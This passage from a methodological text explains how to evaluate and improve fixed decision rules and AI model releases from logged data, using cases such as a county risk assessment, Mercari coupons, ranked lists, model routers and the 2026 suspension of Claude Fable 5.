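𝓜 contains every outcome function that fits the log and satisfies the assumption. In the example, the safe policy would recommend savings at 15% interest and keep the card advice at 20%.

The existing rule is the fallback because the log determines its value, so its worst-case value is its true value. The chosen policy's worst-case value is at least as good as that, and its true value is at least as good as its worst-case value, so it can't do worse than the existing rule if the assumption is true. With a finite log, Ben-Michael and colleagues widen 𝓜 to allow for sampling error, and the guarantee becomes approximate and holds only with a chosen probability.

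This caution gives up some improvement. In one of the paper's artificial examples, an action was better for everyone, but the existing rule took it only for people at level 10 or above on a scale. The safe policy extended the action down to level 4 and raised the average outcome by 2.5%, while taking it for everyone would have raised the average by 4.2%. In the paper's simulations, larger samples brought the safe policy closer to the best one, but it still performed worse.

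### When the violence flag can be relaxed

For Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues limited how fast the effect of showing the judge an assessment, compared with showing none, could change with the number of points. This assumption is easier to defend than a limit on how fast the offence rate itself could change. People with more points may commit more violence whatever the judge sees, but the effect of seeing a flag could still be similar from one point total to the next.

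They set each limit at three times the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighbouring levels. For assessments without a flag, the limit was 4.7 percentage points per point on the scale. For flagged ones, it was 130 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. That figure comes from a jump in the estimated effect between 5 and 6 points. About 16% of people had a flag and only about 5% of those had 6 points, so the estimate at 6 points depends on roughly 15 people.

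Choosing a policy also requires weighing the harm of a flag against the harm of a new violent offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave each flag a weight of 1, since a flag may lead to detention, and varied the weight of an offence. At 80% confidence, the safe policy raised the cut-off from 4 points to 6 if an offence had between 1 and 11 times the weight of a flag, which would remove 95% of flags. If an offence had at least 11 times the weight, the cut-off stayed at 4.

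The break-even point of 11 shows how much uncertainty remains. Removing a flag saves 1, so the worst case must be about one extra violent offence for every 11 people who lose their flag, an increase of about nine percentage points. By comparison, only 5.8% of people in the data committed a new violent offence. Below the break-even point, the method relaxes the rule because the saving from fewer flags outweighs even this increase, not because removing flags has been shown to be harmless.

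Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for changes to other parts of the system. For these, they assumed that each fact about a person adds a fixed amount to the effect, whatever the other facts are.

| Change considered | What carries the cost of 1 | Result at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for the flag | A flag | 6 points if an offence costs less than 11 times as much, otherwise 4 |
| Points for each fact | A flag | Fewer flags if an offence costs less than 5 times as much, otherwise no change |
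| Points for each fact, counting the judge's decisions | A decision to require cash bail | No change |
| Release recommendation | A recommendation of cash bail | No change unless the two costs are about equal |

The additive assumption lets an analyst learn from different combinations of facts. For example, some people with a pending charge have a flag and others don't, so the analyst can estimate how a pending charge alters the effect in both situations. If pairs of facts could interact, the analyst could do this for only 28 of the 1,891 cases, all with the same characteristics.

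The third row weakens the case for relaxing the flag. Cash bail is closer than a flag to the harm that matters, and when Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned the penalty to cash bail instead of the flag, they found no change that was safe at any confidence level above zero. The assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions, so removing flags might not spare many people from cash bail. The finding that the county could safely use fewer flags therefore depends on assigning a penalty to the flag itself.

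In its release recommendations, the formula never recommended a signature bond for anyone who scored 5 or 6 for missing court or for a new offence, so the additive assumption couldn't support a more lenient rule for them. A stricter rule was possible in principle, but at some levels the evidence came from two or three people.

Even when a change passes, the guarantee applies only to the average over everyone, so the new policy can still harm a particular group.

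### How much depends on the smoothness limit

We can't use a log to verify a limit on outcomes it doesn't contain. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend reporting results for several limits. They studied seven classes of pesticide and later high blood pressure in 259 mothers in California. One policy would cut exposure to a single class, neonicotinoids, by up to 20%. Because the women's exposures to different pesticides tended to rise and fall together, even a 5% cut put a quarter of the resulting combinations outside the range of the data.

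A standard method that assumes positivity found a benefit at every size of cut. Koo and colleagues instead allowed the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance from the data. Their intervals included zero for every cut of 5% or more. The intervals from an earlier analysis also included zero, but that analysis evaluated a different policy, which left exposures unchanged wherever a cut would go beyond the data.

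They based the 15-point limit on the slopes of a model fitted inside the data, and they call it a benchmark, not an estimate. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time when the limit was half its correct size. At a quarter of the correct size, coverage fell to 93% and was below 95% in four of the six simulated settings.

An operator can also report the limit at which a conclusion fails. In the debt example, if savings advice has the same success rate at 15% interest as at 10%, it beats card advice at 15% by eight percentage points. The conclusion therefore holds only if the success rate of savings advice changes by less than 1.6 percentage points per point of interest, and someone who knows about household debt can judge whether that is plausible.

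### Three remedies for missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn a new policy when the log lacks some answers: restrict the answers, extrapolate the outcomes, or restrict the policies.

Restricting the answers means forbidding any answer that the logging policy never gave in that context. Under a fixed rule, this leaves one answer per context, so the only permitted policy is the existing rule. The restriction performed poorly even in tests with more varied logs, probably because it often forbade the best answers.

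Extrapolating means filling in the missing outcomes. A cautious analyst fills in the lowest possible outcome, which gives the lower worst-case bound, and a bolder one uses a model's predictions. Ben-Michael and colleagues do something in between, filling in the lowest outcome their assumption allows.

Restricting the policies means considering only those that rarely give untried answers. Sachdeva and colleagues measure how often a policy does so with its *support divergence*:

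$$D(\pi\,|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0}\pi(a\mid x)$$

For outcomes between 0 and 1, D is also the width of the worst-case range, so capping D at 0.05 keeps the range no wider than five percentage points. Analysts can estimate D as one minus the average importance weight, which gives about 0.3 for the earlier log with no savings advice for high-interest users.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these remedies on image-classification and credit-card data, with up to about 80% of actions missing from the logs. Restricting the policies worked well throughout. The doubly robust estimator, which extrapolates with a model, also did well until they withheld some of the model's inputs. They recommend restricting the policies, especially when the model may be wrong.

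That advice is less useful for a fixed rule. Their logs still varied among the remaining actions, so the software could learn which of those worked best. With a fixed rule, a cap on D limits the damage from a bad change but provides no evidence about which change would help. Tamano describes replacing the target policy with one that stays within the log's support, but under a fixed rule only the existing answers have support, so this provides no such evidence either. Extrapolation can provide a reason to change the rule only if its assumptions are sound.

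### Whether caution entrenches the existing rule

A critic could object that this approach favours whatever rule is already in place. Dane County can keep its point weights without showing that they are good, but justifying any alternative requires data that no one can collect while the current rule is in use. If the county keeps the rule, its next log will have the same gaps, and the next analysis will probably reach the same conclusion.

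Li acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a fallback to the baseline "preserves its risks as well as its behavior". Li's fallback adopts the new policy's choice only if the baseline agrees with it or the log covers both choices. This made the difference from the baseline identifiable in all five tests with missing tools. Abstaining whenever the new policy chose an untried tool did worse than leaving the new policy unchanged, because it created differences where both policies had made the same untried choice. But across all 15 tests on public data, the method never established that a new policy was better than the baseline.

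One reply is that keeping the existing rule means only that the log can't justify a change under the stated assumptions, not that the rule is good. The method can also account for the existing rule's known harms, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did by assigning a penalty to each flag.

The operator can also use a less conservative criterion, such as minimising the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available policy. Suppose card advice works for 78% of users and savings advice would work for between 65% and 95%. An operator who chooses the policy with the best worst case would keep the card advice. But switching could lose at most 13 points, while staying could forgo 17, so an operator minimising regret would switch to savings advice. The operator would then lose the guarantee that users will do no worse than before.

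Neither criterion supplies the missing outcomes, and Li concludes that actions nobody has tried need deliberate exploration. The bounds help choose where to explore, since a trial is most useful where the range is wide and its upper end is well above the present outcome. In Dane County, a trial could randomly withhold the flag from half the people with 4 or 5 points. The existing data include about 290 such people. If a trial enrolled the same number and about 10% committed a new violent offence, the standard error of the difference between the two halves would be about 3.5 percentage points.

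## Finding unintended variation in a coupon rule and a ranked list

A fixed rule can still produce something close to an experiment where its advice changes. Suppose again that the debt assistant recommends savings to users who pay 10% interest or less, and the card to everyone else. Users at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost alike but get opposite advice. If 80% of users just below the cut-off miss no payments and 74% of users just above it do the same, then savings advice probably raises that share by about six points for people who pay around 10%.

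Economists call this design regression discontinuity. It assumes that the average outcome under each kind of advice changes smoothly around the cut-off. The design would fail if card companies also changed their minimum payment at 10%, because that could also cause a jump in the outcome. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends checking that people on the two sides of the cut-off are otherwise alike.

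The analyst must also choose how far from the cut-off to look. Including everyone within one point of interest on each side gives more data, but the two groups differ by about one point of interest on average. If success rates fall as interest rises, regardless of the advice, the raw comparison makes savings look better than it is. Analysts therefore usually fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the cut-off.

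This works best with finely graded scores. Dane County's violence scale uses whole points, so the nearest people on either side of the flag's cutoff have 3 and 4 points and differ by something substantial, such as a pending charge.

### Mercari's coupon rule

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to Mercari, an online marketplace in Japan and the US, in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*. The company ran a promotion for people who had signed up four days earlier and hadn't bought anything. Customers who received a coupon and made a purchase earned 900 points (about 8 dollars) towards later purchases.

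Mercari had trained a model on an earlier randomised test to predict how much a coupon would change each customer's purchases. The model used more than 200 features. The rule recommended a coupon for every customer whose predicted effect was in the top 80%, and for nobody else.

Rules with this many inputs, especially those that choose among several answers, may have a complicated boundary instead of one visible cut-off. Narita and colleagues therefore measure how close each customer is to the boundary by averaging the rule's answers over a small neighbourhood:

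$$p_\delta(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{|B(x,\delta)|}\int_{B(x,\delta)}\pi_0(a\mid x^*)\,dx^*$$

B(x, δ) is the ball of radius δ around the customer's features, and |B| is its volume. In practice, they scaled the continuous features to a common spread, drew 100 slightly altered copies of each customer from the ball, and ran the rule on every copy. If 60 copies get a coupon, the customer's *approximate propensity* is 0.6. The customer's real propensity is either 0 or 1, because the rule would treat the actual customer the same way every time.

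Customers far from the boundary have an approximate propensity of 0 or 1 and drop out. For the rest, Narita and colleagues fit

$$r_i=\alpha+\beta a_i+\gamma\,p_\delta(1\mid x_i)+\text{error}$$

where a is 1 if the rule recommended a coupon and r is an outcome such as spending over the next 18 days. The γ term adjusts for the fact that customers deeper inside the coupon region differ from those outside it, and β is the estimated effect of the recommendation. The value of a new rule π is then the average logged outcome plus β times the change in the share of customers who get a coupon.

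Among all 89,486 customers, those recommended for a coupon spent less than the others by 17% of average spending (standard error 11 points). Narita and colleagues think this is because the rule tends to choose people who are unlikely to buy. Near the boundary, the estimated effect was positive at every radius they tried. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

| Radius δ | Customers used | Effect on spending, as % of the average | Extra spending per extra dollar of points |
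|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,758 | 35 (59) | 80 (130) |
| 0.8 | 4,688 | 82 (39) | 96 (49) |
| 1.2 | 6,016 | 92 (30) | 134 (62) |
| 2.0 | 8,085 | 54 (28) | 94 (49) |
| 3.0 | 9,602 | 72 (21) | 92 (28) |

Mercari keeps 10% of each sale, so a wider campaign pays for itself if each extra dollar of points brings in more than ten dollars of purchases. All five estimates are far above ten, and Narita and colleagues conclude that expanding the campaign would be profitable. But the estimates are imprecise, and an approximate 95% interval excludes ten at only two of the five radii. At the smallest radius, where the customers are most alike, the data are compatible with no effect.

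### Customers far from the cut-off

The comparison measures the coupon's effect on customers near the boundary. To estimate the value of any other rule, Narita and colleagues assume that the effect is the same for everyone. Under that assumption, and using the 72% estimate at the largest radius, offering coupons to the remaining 20% of customers would raise average spending by 0.2 × 72%, or about 14%.

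That assumption is hard to reconcile with the rule, because Mercari built its model to find customers who respond more than others. If the model works, the customers with the lowest predictions benefit least from a coupon, and the 14% is too high.

In the paper's simulations, Narita and colleagues generated 50,000 records from a rule that chose one of five actions without randomness. When each action had the same advantage for everyone, their method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a direct method whose model had the wrong form. When the advantages varied between people, both methods had a typical error of about 0.12.

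Even without the assumption, the study supports Narita and colleagues' smaller claim that lowering the cut-off slightly would probably be worthwhile. Mercari could do that, collect new data around the new cut-off, and decide whether to go further. An operator could extend savings advice in the same way, from 10% interest to 11%, but the operator would learn nothing about users at 25% until the cut-off got near them. Using the present log to evaluate advice for those users would require assumptions like those that produced bounds for Dane County.

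### Clicks on a list in a fixed order

A shopping or video app usually shows several items at once, and users choose among them. Their choices vary even if the app always shows the same list in the same order. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation in place of the missing variation in the rankings.

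The paper's toy example has three items, which can appear in six orders. The old policy always shows them in the order 1, 2, 3. The new policy shows that order 10% of the time and four of the other five orders the remaining 90%. Ordinary importance weighting gives the logged order a weight of 0.1 but has no defined weight for any other order, so the weight is undefined for 90% of the new policy's rankings.

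Every item still gets some clicks under the old policy, so the ratio of click probabilities is always defined:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click, old policy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a click, new policy | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Click weight | 0.69 | 0.78 | 2.4 |

The estimator multiplies whatever followed each click by that item's weight:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a\frac{p_\pi(a\mid x_i)}{p_{\pi_0}(a\mid x_i)}\,c_i(a)\,r_i(a)$$

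Here p is the probability of a click on item a, c is 1 if the user clicked it, and r is the reward that followed, such as a purchase. If users who click item 3 spend ten dollars on average, the item brings in 0.20 × 10 = 2 dollars per user under the old policy. The weight raises the click rate to 0.48 per user, and so the revenue to 0.48 × 10 = 4.80 dollars.

Tanaka and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two conditions, given the true click probabilities:

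- Any item that users might click under the new policy also has some chance of a click under the old one.
- The expected reward from an item, once clicked, doesn't depend on which other items are in the list or on their order.

The proof also assumes that, once the context is known, a user's decision to click is unrelated to what that user would do afterwards. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose 20 in every 100 users want item 3 enough to click it at the bottom of the list, and they spend ten dollars each. Moving it up attracts 28 more, who are less keen and spend four dollars each. The true value is then (20 × 10 + 28 × 4) / 100 = 3.12 dollars per user, not 4.80.

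Calculating the weight of 2.4 also requires knowing how often users would click item 3 near the top, where the old policy never put it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) studies models that separate an item's appeal from the effect of its position, and warns that logs may not allow this if the ranking never swaps items between positions. In Tanaka and colleagues' simulations, estimated click probabilities worked almost as well as the true ones, but the simulated policy could show different users the same items in different orders, which helps with estimation and wouldn't happen with a list that is identical for everybody.

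Tanaka and colleagues also tested the method on real data from KuaiRec, a set of records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that includes nearly every pairing of certain users and videos. Both policies chose six of ten videos without randomness. Click weighting had a lower mean squared error than the standard estimators at every log size, though they report "some non-negligible bias". They attribute this bias to the first condition, since users can't click a video that the old policy left out.

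The test provides little evidence about reordering, however. The viewing data were real, but Tanaka and colleagues generated the click probabilities from a formula that used only the user and the video, not the position. With the true probabilities, every video on both lists would have a weight of 1, and every video that only the new policy showed would have no data. The result therefore mainly shows the benefit of counting the videos that the two lists share, which standard weighting by whole rankings does only when the lists match exactly.

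### Rival bids and borrowed records

In online advertising, the ad with the highest score always wins the slot, so a losing ad has a propensity of zero. But an ad's rivals change from one auction to the next, so an ad with a given score wins some auctions and loses others. In *Breaking Determinism*, Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use this variation. They estimate the distribution of the best rival score and construct approximate propensities from it.

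They compared the method with a two-week randomised test of two click-prediction models at Naver, a South Korean internet company. The method correctly predicted whether the new model would do better or worse on 13 of the 14 days (92.9%), compared with 11 days (78.6%) for a simpler version, which is a small difference. Its errors were no smaller than the simpler version's. The method also ignores the user and the type of ad when it models rival scores, so it could mislead if strong rivals tend to appear when people are more likely to click.

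Variation can also come from other places, since one hospital may never use a treatment that a similar hospital uses often. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2025), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, pool the records of places with similar average outcomes, reweight them to match the place of interest, and use an outcome model to correct for the remaining differences. The estimate is right on average if each treatment is used somewhere in the pool and the model gets the differences between places right. Natsubori and colleagues don't expect the model to do so in practice.

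They tested this on ten artificial "places", made by sampling different mixes of KuaiRec users. With only one record per action in the place of interest, the mean squared error was about a seventh of the best alternative's. But a given user would have responded to a given video the same way in every place. Real hospitals differ in staff and equipment, and the same savings advice may work differently in a country with different interest rates and bankruptcy laws. Records from an earlier version of the same assistant avoid that difficulty but have other problems.

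### Cut-offs in front of a language model

A language model that writes advice rarely has a visible cut-off, but it has a boundary wherever a small change in the question, such as a slightly higher interest rate, changes its recommendation. Narita and colleagues' procedure requires only that the analyst can rerun the rule, so an operator could resubmit each logged question with slightly different balances and interest rates and see how often the recommendation changes. Questions where it changes often are near a boundary. This is practical for numbers, but there is no obvious way to make a small random change to a user's description of a family problem.

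Other software in front of the model may have an explicit cut-off. A router is a program that uses the information it receives to choose which of several models will answer a question. *RouterWorld* (2026) notes that outcomes for the other models are usually unavailable without a costly replay, which means running the questions through those models too. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train routers on logs that contain results for only the model that answered. A replay would produce the other models' answers, but no user outcomes. But if the router sends every question with a difficulty score above 0.7 to a larger model, users whose questions scored 0.69 and 0.71 form two comparable groups with real outcomes.

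A safety classifier, which scores text for possible harm and blocks or alters it above a threshold, creates the same opportunity. The closest precedent is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million Facebook comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers compared comments within 0.05 of each threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that deletion reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 comments or fewer, but hiding had small effects that they couldn't distinguish from zero. They stress that the results apply only at the thresholds Facebook was using. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) used a similar design to study software that flags suspicious Wikipedia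 edits.

Facebook's thresholds weren't strict, because users could report a comment below them and other systems could exempt one above them. A router's effect on advice would also be partial, since both models might recommend the card to most users. In these cases, the analyst divides one jump by another:

$$\text{effect at the cut-off}=\frac{\text{jump in the average outcome}}{\text{jump in the share who receive the advice}}$$

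Suppose 5% of users just below the router's threshold get savings advice, compared with 45% just above it, and the success rate rises by two percentage points. The estimated effect of savings advice on users whose advice depends on which model answers is then 2 / 0.4 = 5 points. With 1,000 users on each side, the standard error of the two-point jump would be about 1.9 points, so the standard error of the effect would be almost 5. Fitting a line on each side would increase that error further.

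The division also assumes that the router affects outcomes only by changing the recommendation. A larger model probably also explains its reasons better, and the analyst can't separate that benefit from the effect of the savings advice. Without the assumption, the comparison measures the effect of switching models at that level of difficulty.

Users can also bias the comparison. If a classifier blocks a user's question, the user may reword it until it passes, so persistent users will be overrepresented just below the threshold. Keeping only each user's first attempt would avoid most of this bias.

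### Answers that list several options

An assistant could also tell every user to either pay off the card or build up savings. Users would act differently despite getting the same advice, and the operator might learn their choices from later messages or bank records. Comparing users who paid off the card with those who saved can give badly misleading results.

Suppose half the users have a steady income. Of these, 50% choose savings, and 90% miss no payments whichever option they choose. Of the rest, 10% choose savings, and 66% miss no payments, again whichever they choose. The success rate in the log will be 86% for savings and about 75% for the card, although the choice makes no difference to anyone.

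If the operator records income, it can compare users with similar incomes. But people also choose for reasons they never mention, such as expecting to lose their job or having a relative who will help with the rent. Click weighting doesn't solve this, because it makes the same assumption, that people who choose an option are no different, given the context, from those who don't. It also counts only rewards that follow a click, but users can miss a payment whether or not they clicked.

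The order of the options may be more useful. A model that samples its words at random might put savings first in some answers and the card first in others, even if it always includes both. Among users with the same context, that order is random, unlike their choice. If 40% choose savings when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, the operator can divide the difference in success rates between the two orders by 0.15. With 50,000 users in each group, the result would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, less than half the standard error from the hundred B answers in the original log.

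This estimate would apply only to users whose choice depends on the order, and it requires the order to affect payments only through that choice. It also requires the model to vary the order often. If the model put the card first in 99.9% of its answers, only about a hundred answers would have the other order, and the standard error would be nearly 30 points.

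## Model changes as natural experiments and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Even an assistant that gives every user the same answer changes when its operator releases a new version. For example, the old version might recommend the card to everyone, while the new one recommends savings to the 8% of users with the lowest interest rates and the card to everyone else. If the operator randomly assigns each user to a version, the log will contain both answers for that 8%, even though neither version picks its advice at random.

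### Where two versions disagree

Suppose a random 10% of users get the new version and each user has one conversation. Out of a million conversations, the new version handles 100,000 and recommends savings in 8,000. Among users for whom the versions disagree, savings advice has a propensity of 0.1 and card advice 0.9. For everyone else, card advice still has a propensity of 1.

To estimate the new version's value, the operator gives each of the 8,000 savings answers a weight of 10. The 920,000 records where the versions agree get a weight of 1, whichever version answered. The effective sample size is about 580,000, compared with 100,000 if the operator uses only the new version's conversations. Like any grouping by advice, this assumes that differences in wording don't affect payments.

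Comparing only the users for whom the versions disagree also makes the effect easier to detect. If savings advice raises the success rate by five points for these users, who are 8% of the total, the new version's average advantage over all users is 0.4 points. Comparing everyone on the new version with everyone on the old one gives a standard error of 0.14 points, so the advantage is about three standard errors. Comparing only the 80,000 users in the 8% gives an effect of five points with a standard error of 0.5, or about ten standard errors. To find those users, the operator has to run both versions on every logged question, so it has to keep the old version working.

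The release provides no evidence about savings advice for the other 92% of users, or about investment advice for anyone, because neither version gives that advice.

Operators often release a new version to a growing share of users, and they need to record what that share was when each answer was sent. Suppose 10% of users get the new version in the first week and 50% in the second, with 100,000 users each week. The success rate for both versions is 80% in the first week and 70% in the second. Pooling the weeks gives 76.4% for the old version and 71.7% for the new one, because most of the new version's users are from the second week. Weighting each record by the inverse of its version's share that week removes this false difference.

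### Comparing changes when nobody randomised

Companies also release versions country by country, or to anyone who chooses them. The users of the two versions may then differ in ways that affect the outcome. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing how much each group changed:

$$\hat\Delta=(\bar r_{T,\text{after}}-\bar r_{T,\text{before}})-(\bar r_{C,\text{after}}-\bar r_{C,\text{before}})$$

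If the success rate rises from 78% to 82% in Canada, which gets the new version (T), and from 75% to 77% in Australia, the comparison group (C), the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that they would have changed by the same amount without the release. Analysts can check whether the groups moved together before the release, but they can't observe how Canada's rate would have changed without it.

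### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model that many developers used to write code, on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The directive barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it removed access for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that global access had returned by July 1.

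Users didn't choose the timing of the suspension, and the reason for it was unrelated to how useful the model's code was. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) therefore treated the 19 days as a natural experiment. The data came from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and someone with permission accepts it by merging it into the project. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped write the change.

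Hua followed 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during the model's first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and never named Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged within seven days. Hua compared each developer's requests with their own requests in other periods and adjusted for changes that all developers shared on a given day.

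Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks marked by automated tests, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%. The benchmark corresponds to the grader here, and the suspension made it possible to check whether the higher-scoring model helped developers finish more work.

| Period in 2026 | Pull requests naming Fable 5 | Merge rate compared with the suspension, in points (95% interval) |
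|---|---|---|
| Before the release, May 26 to June 9 | None | −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1) |
| Available, June 9 to 12 | 82.3% | +0.7 (−3.7 to +5.0) |
| Suspended, June 15 to 30 | 0.9% | Reference |
| Restored, July 2 to 15 | 26.9% | +2.2 (−1.6 to +6.1) |

The differences for the two periods with Fable 5 come from multiplying Hua's estimates per Fable 5 request by the change in the share of requests that named it. Their average is Hua's main result, an increase of 1.4 percentage points with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

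Fable 5's share averaged about 54 points higher when the model was available than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives an effect of 2.7 points per request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. This estimate assumes, as with a router's threshold, that access affects outcomes only through the requests that use the model.

If Fable 5 caused the increase, the effect should have been about three times as large in June, when developers used it for most of their requests, as in July. The June estimate is instead smaller than the July estimate, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the expected pattern. Nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension, yet the gap between the two groups' merge rates changed by 2.6 points between those periods. That change is larger than the main estimate, though chance could also explain it.

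### How much the merge rate could have revealed

Of all the pull requests that the Fable 5 users opened during the suspension, 91.8% were merged within a week, so no model could have raised that rate by more than 8.2 points. The upper end of Hua's interval, 4.3 points, would mean that access to Fable 5 prevented about half of the failures to merge within a week. For requests that actually used the model, the upper end is 8.0 points, which would mean that it prevented nearly all such failures. The suspension alone therefore can't rule out a large benefit.

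Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to the new model during five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026. The merge rate was already 95.0% in the week before an upgrade and changed by −0.9 points afterwards (interval −1.9 to +0.2), so this estimate does exclude a large improvement. But developers chose whether to switch, and Hua's sample included only the requests they gave to the new model. The share of requests they opened in their own projects rose from 64% to 75%, though adjusting for this hardly changed the result. Subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch gives −1.1 points (interval −3.1 to +0.9).

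A bigger problem is that a merge in these data mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished, as Hua acknowledges. Hua looked up who had merged 2,019 of the requests in the suspension study, and 95% of the time it was the author. For 90% of the requests, no other account had given approval. The median request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. If Fable 5 wrote code that was easier to maintain, or saved an hour of corrections before the request was opened, the merge rate wouldn't reflect it.

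Some outcomes with more room to improve didn't change either. About three-quarters of requests were merged within an hour, and the estimated effect of access on that share was zero, plus or minus 5.8 points. Automated checks don't depend on the author's opinion, and 19% of the requests that ran them in the upgrade study had a failure. That share rose by 0.3 points after upgrades (interval −1.4 to +2.0). These results make it less likely that upgrades greatly improved the code but the merge rate was already too high to show it.

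Only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests named a model in their description, so the records rarely showed which model did the work. Among the Fable 5 users, the share of all requests with any line crediting Claude fell from 16.5% in the three release days to 6.7% during the suspension. Developers may have moved easier or harder tasks to other tools. Hua repeated the analysis with every request these users opened and found an increase of 0.5 points, but only 14% of those requests in June and 2% in July were known to have used Fable 5. If no others used it, even a ten-point benefit per Fable 5 request would have raised the average by less than one point.

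Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model can already do. As in the earlier calculation about disagreements, if the choice between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 affected whether a request succeeded in only 10% of cases, an average effect of 1.4 points would mean an effect of 14 points in those cases. Public records don't show which cases these are. Anthropic or a large customer could look for them by giving both models the same logged tasks, then comparing the real outcomes where the models' solutions differed.

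### What came back on July 1

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several differences between the suspended service and the restored one. A new safety classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and needed usage credits after that. Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5 the day before the restoration, and the July 4 holiday fell in the first week after it.

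The July comparison therefore measures the combined effect of several changes, and Opus 4.8 may have done some of the work that developers gave to Fable 5. Even random assignment would measure only the combined effect, as with a router that switches models. If a new debt-advice version recommended savings more often but also remembered earlier conversations, the operator could separate the two effects by randomising the changes independently, so that some users get the new advice without the new memory.

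People who choose a model also differ from those who don't. Hua pooled requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August and found that those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the gap was 0.9 points, which chance could explain. Most of the apparent advantage came from differences in who used each model and on which projects.

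### Change.org's writing tool

A staged release by country avoids some of these problems, because users can't easily opt in. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. All users in the United States, Britain and Canada got it eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare about 42,000 petitions from those weeks with about 237,000 from before the tool existed.

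The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110, and petitions became more alike. But the estimated change in the share that received a comment within 30 days was −2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to +1.3). Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in countries that had it. If access to the tool affected comments only through those petitions, the upper end of the interval implies that the tool raised each one's chance of a comment by about 2.7 points.

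Human raters scored petitions written with access to the tool almost one standard deviation higher on writing quality and persuasiveness. Before the tool's release, both scores had predicted which petitions would attract support, but afterwards the relationship weakened or reversed. An operator who had checked a grader against the older petitions would have found that its scores predicted outcomes, and so would have expected the tool to help.

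Corpus and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that people feel less ownership of a petition they didn't write and so do less to promote it. A well-written petition may once have been a sign of a committed author. If so, quality and support really were correlated in the old log, but better text without the commitment wouldn't bring the support. The researchers couldn't test this explanation against alternatives, such as readers distrusting text that looked machine-written.

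The main comparison depends heavily on Australia, since anything else that changed petitioning there during those eleven weeks would distort it. An analysis that added New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave consistent results. Evidence from people who wrote two petitions is weaker. Among those who gained access between the two petitions, the odds of a comment fell by 25%. But the odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times, so gaining access can't account for much of the decline.

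Change.org ran A/B tests for 26 weeks before the full launch. This period might have produced better evidence than the comparison between countries, but Corpus and colleagues had to leave it out because they didn't know which users, or what share of them, had the tool. A company that keeps those records can later use them as propensities, even for questions that nobody had in mind during the test.

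### Releases that reach everyone at once

If every user gets a new version on the same day, no comparison group remains. A simple comparison of outcomes before and after would also pick up advertising, news coverage and the season. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes to use the fact that a model improves more at some tasks than at others. A user's exposure to quality is

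$$Q_{it}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{c,v(t)}$$

where w is the share of user i's earlier activity that went to task c, and q is the rated quality of the current version v at that task. The analyst subtracts the average exposure under each version, then tests whether users with higher exposure are more active. The shares come from before the change, because people may move towards tasks that the new version does well.

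Tribbia tested the method on artificial data for 100,000 users and three versions. It recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect on active days, and correcting for noise in the activity shares raised this to 102%. Using people's current activity instead of their earlier activity recovered only 62%. For the risk of leaving the service, the method overestimated the effect by 36%.

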